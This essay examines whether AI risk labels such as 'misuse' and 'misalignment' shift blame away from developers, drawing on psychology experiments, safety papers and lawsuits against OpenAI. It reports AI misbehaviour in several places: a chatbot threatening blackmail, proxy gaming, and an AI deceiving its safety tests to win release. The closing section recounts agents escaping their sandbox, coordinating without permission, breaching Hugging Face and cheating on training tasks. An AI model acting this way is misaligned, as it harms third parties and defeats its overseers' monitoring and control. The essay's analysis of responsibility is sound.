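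Byrnes came to think that "accident" and "misuse" are a bad dichotomy for the dangers of AGI. He gave the example of a war in which the AGIs on both sides do what their generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire, which would be neither an accident nor misuse. He still used "accident" for everything the designers never wanted, however reckless they were, but promised to add clarifications for people who understand the word differently. So the two men largely agreed that the pair is inadequate but still disagreed about the word. The current taxonomies all go beyond the pair, which answers the objection to the dichotomy. The added categories do less to address the case of the negligent company unless one of them covers its negligence.

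### How people choose the cause

Byrnes suspected that he and Krueger might speak different dialects, or come from fields that use the word differently. Experiments can settle that kind of question better than examples can. Psychologists have spent decades studying a closely related question, which is how people choose what to call "the cause" when an event has many causes, as most do.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews experiments in which people generally judged later events in a chain to be more causal than earlier ones. This preference almost disappeared when the person who acted earlier had broken a norm and the person who acted later had not. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that people tend to favor free and deliberate human acts over natural events when they name a cause, and later experiments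 confirmed this.

The philosophers Hitchcock and Knobe gave a more general account in 2009. In one example, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red one is not. When both do, people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although the black wire was just as necessary. Blame doesn't explain this, since people don't blame wires, so Hitchcock and Knobe think that people pick as the cause whatever departed from the way things should be, which is often also the most sensible thing to fix. The psychologist Mark Alicke thought that the wish to blame affects judgments of cause more directly. In his best-known experiment, from 1992, a man speeds home and crashes into another car. Participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from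 his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present, even though he drove the same way.

On either account, a reader who learns that "misuse" caused a harm will probably assume that the user did something wrong and that the other people involved behaved more or less normally. The argument that a proximate cause does not settle who is to blame is still valid, but people seldom separate cause from blame, and taxonomy authors may not either. If they don't, that would explain why Hendrycks and colleagues put "Weak Safety Culture" under organizational risks.

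Carro and Lagnado tested how this works when one of the parties is an AI. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a user, an AI system and a series of hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, he only tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking by itself. In the third, the system starts to seek power after talking to the user and decides on its own to get money by hacking. Between 52 and 56 people rated each party's blame in each version from 0 to 100.

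| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user chose both | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The taxonomies would put the first version under misuse and the other two under misalignment. The AI does the hacking in all three, so it is closer to the harm each time, but participants blamed the user much more when he had ordered it. The gap was 0.96 standard deviations in the first version, and 0.48 and 0.44 in the others. People thus divided the blame between user and machine much as the taxonomies' categories suggest, without having been shown the categories. This gives the defenders some support, because calling a case "misuse" may do little more than record a judgment that most people would reach by themselves.

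However, participants who read these versions could rate only the user and the AI, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether either one draws blame away from a company. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the chain. Participants judged the developer to be a strong cause despite its distance from the harm. They also judged the user to be less of a cause than before, but their view of the AI did not drop. People seem to hold the developer responsible when the story mentions it, so it matters whether the story does.

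### Experiments on wording

Small changes in grammar can affect how much people blame someone. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a restaurant fire. Some participants read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more, and another team has since replicated the result.

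The closest parallel to the quarrel over "accident" is research on traffic. Tara Goddard of Texas A&M University and three colleagues gave people differently worded reports of a crash. One edit, described in Rutgers' *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), changed "a pedestrian was hit and killed" to "a pedestrian was hit and killed by a car". Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany in 2025 with 1,537 participants matched to the German population by age, gender, income and region. Each participant read one of three versions of an invented newspaper article and divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the pedestrian, the driver and anything else.

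The first version used the usual language of German newspapers, calling the crash an *Unfall* (accident) and saying that a car struck a pedestrian. The second called it a *Kollision*, used active verbs and said that a driver hit him. The driver's share of the responsibility rose from 43.5 to 48.1 percent, and the pedestrian's fell from 48.9 to 44.4. The third version also reported that five pedestrians had died in the city that year, described the road, and left out the claim that the driver had not seen the man. The driver's share then rose to 54.8 percent, and the pedestrian's fell to 33.2.

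This supports Krueger on the direction of the effect, but is only weak evidence that the effect is large. Changing the wording shifted blame by less than five points, and "accident" was only one of several words that changed. The researchers also used "accident" when they asked all three groups who was responsible, which may have weakened any effect the word had. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola themselves mention research suggesting that the English word has less effect than style guides assume on whether people think a crash was preventable.

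The third version is more relevant to Shah's doubts about "structural". German readers who learned about the road and the other deaths blamed the driver more, and also gave more support to changing the road and less to campaigns that appeal to individuals. They may have blamed the driver more because this version left out that the driver had failed to see the man. A report of a dangerous road also differs from a theory about incentives. Still, the result is evidence that people can blame a person and a system at the same time.

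Experiments on AI have mostly compared wording that presents the system as an agent with wording that presents it as a tool. Critics fear that if people think of the machine as an agent, they will see its makers as less responsible. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* About 320 people read either that an artist had used an AI tool to make a picture or that an AI artist had made it. In some versions the picture sold at a famous auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. With the agent wording, readers gave the AI more responsibility and the artist less, but they also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The changes for the two humans were moderate, a little over a third of a standard deviation by a rough calculation from the published statistics. Participants who had to divide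 $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans showed the same pattern.

The artist roughly corresponds to an AI system's user, and the technologist to its developer. Describing the machine as an agent therefore moved responsibility from the user toward the developer, the opposite of what the blame-shifting charge predicts. The experiment is limited evidence about companies, because the technologist was a person and a copyright fine is a small harm. Epstein and colleagues also point out that the AI in the agent version both behaved more independently and sounded more human, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

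Petersen and Almor's study comes closer to the critics' concern. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several patients ended up in the hospital and one died. One version presents the chatbot as an agent that "made an error", and the other as a product of the company Health A.I. The company's average responsibility rating was 72.1 out of 100 with the agent wording and 69.3 with the product wording, and the AI's rating hardly changed. These averages do not show what Petersen and Almor conclude, which is that the agent wording makes people hold the company less responsible.

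The conclusion comes from a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI. Petersen and Almor had reason to use a model, because many students gave ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages a poor guide. But the model's result for the company is only just significant (p = 0.036), and the two texts differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version describes the advice as an error. The tool version does not name the company in the sentence about the dangerous advice, and both versions end with families preparing to sue the company. With either wording, students held the company far more responsible than the AI or the patients. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that wording protects companies, but fairly good evidence that readers blame a company when they know it made the product.

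In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that scammers made convincing with a cloned voice. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36 percent of them gave the AI some. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked again. The victim or the user now got part of the AI's share in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

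Even a little blame can be expensive for a victim. Suppose a jury finds someone 1 percent at fault for his own loss of $100,000. He can recover $99,000 under the ordinary rule of comparative negligence, but nothing under the stricter rule of contributory negligence. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary any wording, so their result doesn't show that a word like "misalignment" makes people blame the machine. But if such a word does, their result gives critics reason to care, because that blame may not all pass to the company. On the other hand, Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, though the jurors were also more suspicious of injured people.

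Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, are more hopeful about blame that people direct at machines. They agree that an AI cannot be responsible, but think investigators can use such blame as a clue. For example, if people complain that they do not understand what a system did, its designers have probably failed to make it transparent. If people complain that they could not overrule it, the institution that deployed it probably relies on it too much. This is an opinion article, and its proposal depends on somebody following up the clue, which nobody did for the jurors.

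Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the taxonomies' own labels. Carro and Lagnado changed what happened in the story, and the others changed the grammar, the surrounding facts or the list of parties that people could blame. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility, in cases ranging from a wrong answer in a student's homework to someone generating a fake news headline, but its subject is humanlike descriptions of AI. In a simple direct test, researchers could tell all participants that a company ignored a warning and that its agent then wiped a hospital's records, but vary whether they call this a "malfunction", a case of "misalignment", a "structural risk" or nothing. Participants would divide the responsibility among parties that include the company, and then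 say what they wanted the government to do.

Judging by the German crash reports, the label might change the company's share of the blame by a few points, and leaving out the ignored warning would probably change it much more. The label's effect could be larger for AI, since most people know far less about AI than about cars. In Petersen and Almor's experiment, the agent wording led only students with little experience of AI to hold the chatbot more responsible.

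## Misuse safeguards as a duty of developers

Terrorists don't follow recommendations, so the taxonomies' advice about misuse is for those who might stop them, mostly AI companies but also governments. Defenders can therefore reply that calling a harm "misuse" does not excuse the company, because the category also gives the company a duty to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues and Shah and colleagues offer their recommendations as ways to reduce risk, though, not as an answer to critics.

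### What the two papers ask of developers

Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep the most dangerous systems on their own servers, control how customers use them, and check who customers are before giving them access. They would require a developer to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before publishing it for anyone to copy and alter. They add that these restrictions don't justify withholding harmless information, such as facts about training data that outsiders need to study bias. They also want developers of general-purpose systems to remove biological data from the training material, or biological skills from the finished system.

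The chapter on malicious use also covers well-meaning developers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, and they give the example of a research team that publishes a biological model to speed up medicine and thereby makes it available to people who want a weapon. If many teams could publish such a model, the most optimistic team decides for everyone. If ten teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the model safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 percent. This is a good reason to require proof of safety before release instead of trusting each team's judgment.

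Shah and colleagues start from tests of what a model can do. If it lacks the skills to help with a severe attack, they think it needs no special safeguards. If it has them, the company should train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for people trying to get around the refusals, and give only vetted users access to the dangerous skills. A separate team then tries to break the safeguards. Because a real attacker might put in far more effort, this team gets an unfair advantage, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. The company sets out its evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

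| | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Shah and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | prove minimal risk before open release; remove biological data or skills | test for dangerous skills; train the model to refuse; try to break the safeguards |
| Access | cloud services, customer checks, controls on computing hardware | vetted users and uses only |
| During use | detect unusual behavior | detect attempts to reach dangerous skills, and respond |
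| Theft of the model | information security (listed under organizational risks) | limit who can reach the model's weights alone |
| Wider society | monitoring wastewater for pathogens, better protective equipment | use AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly |
| After a harm | legal liability for the company | not covered |

DeepMind's paper also contains an argument for asking so much of developers. Societies already have norms, laws, police and intelligence services that are fairly good at preventing deliberate mass harm. Shah and colleagues think AI could weaken these defenses by giving more people the skills to attack, helping attackers avoid detection, and changing faster than institutions can adapt. Although they do not say so, it follows easily that a developer who weakens other people's defenses has some obligation to make up for it.

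The two papers differ more in who enforces the duties. DeepMind's measures are the company's own plan, which it could relax or drop. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to require some of their measures and courts to hold companies liable.

### Who pays

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for legal liability because developers and providers have more control over the systems than anyone else, and so may be best placed to reduce the risks. Their example is strict liability, under which even a careful company pays for harm, rather than the usual alternative of liability only for negligence. They expect companies to respond by taking fewer risks and buying insurance, which would bring the price of an AI service closer to its real cost to society.

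Suppose a company can earn $50 million by releasing a model. Even with every reasonable safeguard, there is a 1 percent chance that criminals will use the model to do $8 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $80 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes those safeguards pays nothing if the damage occurs, so it will release the model. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $80 million, so it will not. Strict liability therefore affects whether companies release a system as well as how carefully they do it, which should appeal to critics who complain that the taxonomies take the building of AI for granted.

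The calculation only works if the company can pay for the harm. If everything it owns is worth $100 million, that is the most it can lose, and a 1 percent chance of losing it costs $1 million on average, so the company will release the model under either rule. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story about the leaked bioengineering model, the developer is a startup and the extremists' virus kills millions. No court could make a startup pay for that much harm. They mention insurance as something companies would buy, but a company with little to lose has little reason to buy it unless the law requires it.

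"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" ends its liability proposal with a weaker demand that, whatever rule a country chooses, companies be liable for harms they could have averted with more careful development, testing or standards. This is close to negligence, and closer than the stronger proposal to what the Center for AI Safety has tried to turn into law. Its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after several large AI companies opposed it.

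### From a duty to blame

A duty to prevent future harm differs from blame for past harm, but people are usually blamed when they fail in their duties. If a swimmer drowns while a lifeguard and a sunbather are both reading magazines, the lifeguard is much more to blame. The taxonomies' lists of safeguards therefore help the critics, because an inquiry can compare a company's conduct with them. If a company sells a model without testing whether it could help build a bioweapon, DeepMind's paper is evidence that a leading developer knew by 2025 that such tests were necessary.

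But the lists can also help the company, which may argue that it did everything on them and that the rest was the user's fault. A company can even accept a duty to future customers while denying blame for what happened to a past one, and something like this has happened in the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian.

Thubron recounts in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions, that the company put profits before children's safety, and that it failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about.

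In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI mainly argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. Misuse was its fallback argument. "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", as Futurism quotes the filing, OpenAI attributed the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" to Raine's misuse and his unauthorized, unintended, unforeseeable or improper use of ChatGPT.

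OpenAI, facing blame, has used the word "misuse", and even the idea of a proximate cause, to direct responsibility toward a user, which is very nearly what the critics predicted. It also pointed out that its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide and tell users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. Maitra and colleagues object to the warning under ChatGPT because it leaves the checking to the user, and a similar clause is now part of OpenAI's defense in court.

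Manufacturers were pleading misuse in product cases long before anyone classified the risks of AI, and lawyers use the term more broadly than the taxonomies do. In product law, a person can misuse a ladder by standing on its top step. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "malicious use" for people who intentionally cause large-scale harm to others, and Shah and colleagues deal only with harm to humanity as a whole, so neither category was meant for a case like the teenager's. Under DeepMind's broad definitions, sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes, is an example of misalignment. If the family's allegations are true, the case would count as misalignment under that taxonomy, which is a less convenient label for OpenAI than the misuse its lawyers pleaded.

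Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called it amazing that the company faulted Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". His objection has merit. Training a model, monitoring conversations and checking customers are things a company does and can fail at, whereas a rule in the terms of service is for the user to follow. Such a rule costs the company almost nothing and lets it blame any user who breaks it. The measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against misuse, and the ones Shah and colleagues list in their summary, are all for the company to carry out. A company therefore cannot cite its terms of service as evidence that it has done what the taxonomies ask.

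No court appears to have decided whether the misuse defense works. The most recent order reported in the Raine case is procedural. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the suit with others against OpenAI, 12 in all, for common handling on February 3, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) adds that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge takes over. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a review by lawyers, notes that the Raine court has not resolved duty, defect or causation, the questions that matter for blame. A similar Florida suit against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, got a little further. The judge let claims about faulty design and missing warnings go ahead without deciding whether a chatbot is a "product",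 and the parties then settled.

The Raines are relying on strict liability, the kind of rule that Hendrycks and colleagues give as their example. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT is subject to strict product liability and was defective because it did not perform safely. If they win on that ground, strict liability will apply to chatbots without any new law. If the court decides that a chatbot is not a product, they will have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

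### Misuse that a company could foresee

The most important word in OpenAI's list may be "unforeseeable". Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse may reduce the damages but does not fully excuse the maker.

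The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the dangers of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use. It defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Providers cannot avoid this duty by forbidding the misuse in their terms, because the definition already covers people using systems in ways they are not supposed to.

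This concept suits the Raine case better than the taxonomies' "misuse" does, because it covers people who are careless, young or in distress as well as people who want to do damage. It also makes OpenAI's position look weaker. OpenAI bans requests for advice about suicide, and its chatbot told the boy more than 100 times to seek help, so the company evidently foresaw that people in crisis would write to it. OpenAI could answer that it foresaw such conversations in general but could not have foreseen this death, or that its safeguards were reasonable even if they failed.

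The AI Act, however, only partly supports the critics. Its duty on foreseeable misuse applies to systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and a general chatbot does not automatically count as one. A breach can lead to a fine but does not by itself entitle a harmed family to compensation. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 does more for injured people. It makes foreseeable use part of the test for whether a product is defective, and its preamble gives children's behavior as an example of misuse that makers should expect.

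Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers another suit against OpenAI, in which a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Here the harm would be misuse in the taxonomies' sense, because the gunman meant to hurt people. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. A defense based on ignorance rewards a company for not monitoring its users. DeepMind's recommendation that developers monitor for dangerous users would remove this incentive, but only if it were a legal duty, because a company that monitors voluntarily learns things it could later be blamed for ignoring.

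In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates have sued. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one by Adams's estate, partly because a chatbot might encourage self-harm without encouraging harm to others, or the reverse. The ruling does not address misuse, but the two claims are a good test of the concept because Adams took no part in the conversations. OpenAI can still argue that her son's conduct caused her death, but not that she misused the product.

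Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, before these cases had finished. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August.

### When the developer means the harm

DeepMind's four risk areas do not cover harm that the developer intends. Misuse and misalignment must both go "against the intent of the developer". Under the paper's fuller definitions, a mistake must have consequences the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends. A company that deliberately builds a system to rig an election therefore falls into none of the four areas.

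Shah and colleagues describe their definition of misuse as similar to one from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage and others. The 2018 definition covers any individual or organization that uses AI to undermine someone else's security, whatever the developer wanted, so it can apply to the developer itself. Shah and colleagues add the developer's intent, which makes misuse depend on what the company wants.

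Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. A government afraid of bioterrorists might put everybody under surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted few, who might then use it to stay in power. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but an AI system that helps to run one would not die. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that companies with powerful AI could manipulate customers into spending more against their own interests and gain enough political influence to drown out citizens, and that companies might do this while knowing their systems were harmful.

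This is strong evidence against the claim that "misuse" always means misuse by users. The remedies at the end of the chapter are less impressive. Three of the four groups of measures (biosecurity, restricted access and the detection of unusual behavior) mainly aim to stop outsiders. Only liability targets companies directly, and suing a company is little help once it has captured the government. Hendrycks and colleagues see the tension, and ask for a balance between access to AI and the powers of the state. In their ideal future, democratic institutions control any extremely dangerous systems that exist, under strong checks. But they give developers several specific tasks to prevent bottom-up misuse, and say much less about how anyone would prevent top-down misuse.

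*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, lists the heads of AI projects among the people who might seize power, along with heads of state and military officials. Davidson and his colleagues note that a coup has always needed many helpers, who can refuse, and argue that a leader would need far fewer if AI systems could replace soldiers, officials and engineers. They worry about three things in particular. AI workers might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law or the institution. Somebody might build secret loyalties into systems that others, such as an army, then use. And a small group might have sole access to the most powerful abilities, such as hacking or weapons design.

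To prevent a coup, they want AI systems to refuse to help with one no matter who asks, including people inside the company. They also want outsiders to check systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest AI capabilities. Some of these measures are much like ordinary misuse safeguards, but they also apply to the developer's own leaders.

DeepMind's definition could cover part of this, depending on who counts as "the developer". Suppose a chief executive secretly orders the company's best unreleased model to plan a takeover, against the board's wishes. If the developer is the company as an institution, he is a user acting against its intent, so this is misuse, and monitoring might catch him as long as the monitors do not report to him. But if the board approves, or if the leadership trains a secret loyalty into a system that the army will buy, the system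 does what its developer intended, so the definition does not cover the most dangerous cases. Replacing "against the intent of the developer" with "against the law or the rights of others" would probably fix this, though DeepMind would then have to decide whose law counts.

### Whether developers can do the job

Critics of the word "misuse" think it lets developers off too lightly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make nearly the opposite complaint. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, because whether a piece of work is harmful depends on circumstances the model has no information about.

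The best example in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model can write a polite message asking the reader to click on a link without knowing whether the link leads to a newsletter or a fake bank, and the text is the same in both cases. If the model refuses all such requests, it becomes useless to honest businesses, and a criminal who is refused can ask for harmless-looking pieces one at a time. Email filters and web browsers can check the link itself. Narayanan and Kapoor add that training models to refuse has proved very brittle, and they expect it to remain so because the root problem is that the model lacks context.

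If they are right, the liability proposal rests on a mistaken premise, that developers are always best placed to reduce the risk. Legal economists would ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and the answer varies. It may well be the email provider in a phishing case, while for an engineered virus it could be the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can check what their customers order. Always holding the AI developer liable would give these other companies less reason to act.

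The argument is much weaker for the Raine case. Nobody stood between the boy and the chatbot, so there was no equivalent of an email filter. The context was available, since Raine wrote about his state of mind in the conversations, and OpenAI itself relies on a full reading of his chat history. Checking a user's age, noticing a dangerous pattern over months of messages and alerting a parent all happen outside the model, but only the company can do them. A developer that quoted Narayanan and Kapoor in its defense would therefore have to show that somebody else was able to help.

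Shah and colleagues agree with them to some extent. Besides training the model to refuse, they recommend monitoring, vetting users and strengthening society's defenses, none of which depends on what the model understands. They also judge dangerous skills by how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want developers to measure this marginal risk. Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter test for open release, requiring developers to show that the model poses minimal risk of catastrophe. The two standards can lead to different decisions. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium no better than a library book does, its marginal risk is close to zero, but a developer might still struggle to prove that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe.

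Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that keeping AI in few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one company's system would then affect everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear top-down misuse, but they still recommend restricting access to the most dangerous systems. Tighter restrictions make more depend on the developer's own good intentions.

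## Misalignment as a failure of the developer

Giving an AI system the right aims is the developer's job, so anyone who calls a system misaligned is blaming its developer, much as anyone who calls a bridge unsound is blaming its engineers. This is the natural reply to critics who think the word puts the blame on the machine. No taxonomy author seems to have made this reply to a critic, so it is reconstructed here from what the taxonomies ask developers to do. The reply also depends on how readers picture the system, because "misaligned" can describe a badly built thing or an agent that behaved badly.

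### The defect and the agent

In their chapter on rogue AIs, Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI both as a product that can fail, like a car's brakes, and as an agent that can do wrong, like an accountant who steals from a client. People ask the manufacturer to explain the brake failure, but they ask the accountant to explain the theft before they ask the firm.

| | A product with a defect | An agent that acts |
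| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | the maker sets a poor goal or releases the system too early | the system pursues a goal of its own |
| Example in the chapter | hospital software that judges how sick people are by what their care has cost | a system that passes its safety tests in order to be released |
| Who has to explain | the manufacturer | the machine |
| Obvious remedy | better training, a recall, compensation | containment, an off-switch |

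Hendrycks and colleagues begin the chapter with two Microsoft chatbots that misbehaved, and they blame the company. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot, and said on its website that it had filtered the bot's data. Tay was writing hateful tweets within a day. In February 2023, Microsoft gave some users access to a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and ruin him. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Microsoft had not learned its lesson from Tay and "continues to rush its products to market".

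Their next topic, proxy gaming, also originates with the developer. A developer that cannot measure what it wants gives the system a target that is easier to measure, and the system hits that target without doing what the developer wanted. The hospital software, for example, used past spending as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the software picked out fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have.

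The AI becomes the main actor when the chapter turns to power and deception. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a rogue AI, unlike an oil spill, would resist the people trying to contain it. They compare a deceptive AI to Volkswagen, whose cars produced low emissions only in the laboratory, which puts the AI company in the position of the regulator that was fooled. In their story about such a system, the developer tests it extensively, retrains it until it passes and releases it in good faith. It would be hard to call this developer careless, although it might still have to pay under strict liability.

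The two pictures come together in their summary of the argument about AIs that seek power. It has three premises:

1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Agents that people control imperfectly are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and may still be attractive to deploy.
3. Some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

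Two of the three premises are mostly about what developers will do, so a reader who accepts the argument has little reason to blame the machine alone.

Their phrase for AI control, "an inherent problem with this technology", is more ambiguous. It could be an excuse, since a difficulty that every developer faces is no particular developer's fault. But the law often assigns more responsibility when a danger is inherent. A company that blasts rock with explosives, for example, is usually strictly liable, because care cannot remove the danger and the company chose to blast. AI companies also chose to build their systems, and the phrase helps them only if readers forget this.

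The remedies at the end of the chapter assign much of the work to parties other than developers. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep AIs out of high-risk settings until someone has conclusively shown they are safe, and to refuse open-ended orders such as making as much money as possible. They ask governments to agree on a shared off-switch, and industry, foundations and governments to fund research. They also want cloud providers to be liable if rogue AIs survive on their computers. A reader who looked only at this list could conclude that cloud providers should be liable and developers should not. The chapter on malicious use proposes holding developers liable, but the remedies for rogue AIs do not repeat that proposal.

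Shah and colleagues address nearly all of their advice about misalignment to the developer, who they say should treat even a carefully trained system as an untrusted insider. This combines the two pictures in a way that suits the critics, because a company that knows its agent may be untrustworthy has less excuse for not monitoring it.

### Human-like words

The critics' best case concerns vocabulary. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to headlines in which AI systems "lie", "scheme" or "want" things, and to laws in which they "make" decisions. "Rogue" is a similar term, since a rogue is somebody who has stopped obeying. The argument is roughly that people choose a system's training data, objectives, thresholds and setting, and decide whether to use its output, but "AI makes a decision" presents all these choices as one act by a machine. It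 also holds that technology companies profit from the impression that their products are intelligent, and that when something goes wrong, "the system decided" makes it less clear who is responsible than "the company released a model with known limitations".

Brookings proposes that lawmakers describe AI systems as classifying, scoring or ranking, and use "decide" only for people and institutions. For example, they would write that a specific contractor uses a face-matching program with specific thresholds, and that a specific developer trained it, instead of writing that AI verifies identity.

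This works well for face matching, where a person can specify nearly everything that matters in advance. It works less well for a system that takes thousands of steps toward a goal, because nobody chose the individual steps and investigators need a way to describe them. The article concedes that "agent" is a legitimate technical term for a system that selects actions to do well on some measure. Experiments have also found that describing AI as an agent has small and inconsistent effects on how much people blame the company.

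Killoran and Park share the worry that institutions will hide behind their algorithms. They grant that an AI system may be too opaque for anyone to trace a harm to one design decision, but argue that this doesn't excuse the institution. Full tracing is also rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where people still hold designers and managers responsible.

In their main example, however, an insurer insisted that people were in charge, because blaming the machine would have hurt its defense. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it knowingly used an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

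Even if an AI is a real agent, the company that deployed it might still be responsible for the harm it does. Under an old legal rule, employers have to pay for harm that their employees do in the course of their work, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a legal paper by Anat Lior that applies this rule to AI by analogy. But an employer usually does not have to pay if, for example, a delivery driver abandons his route to rob a house for his own benefit.

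### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents got out of their isolated environment, communicated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol.

At first, describing the attacker as an AI agent hid the company behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had stopped an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face blamed an AI-agent system without knowing which model powered it. After OpenAI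 came forward on July 21, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke of OpenAI's intent, saying he strongly believed it had not been malicious.

In the first sentence of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, the models do everything. They "circumvented controls" and "compromised" systems. "We" becomes the subject later, where the company explains what it had left undone, and the admissions are substantial:

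- OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- With the set-up that ChatGPT customers use, the models' tendency to attack computer systems in such tests can fall more than a hundredfold.
- Training had rewarded cheating. One agent copied the finished program it was supposed to recreate, and got a high score for it.
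- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

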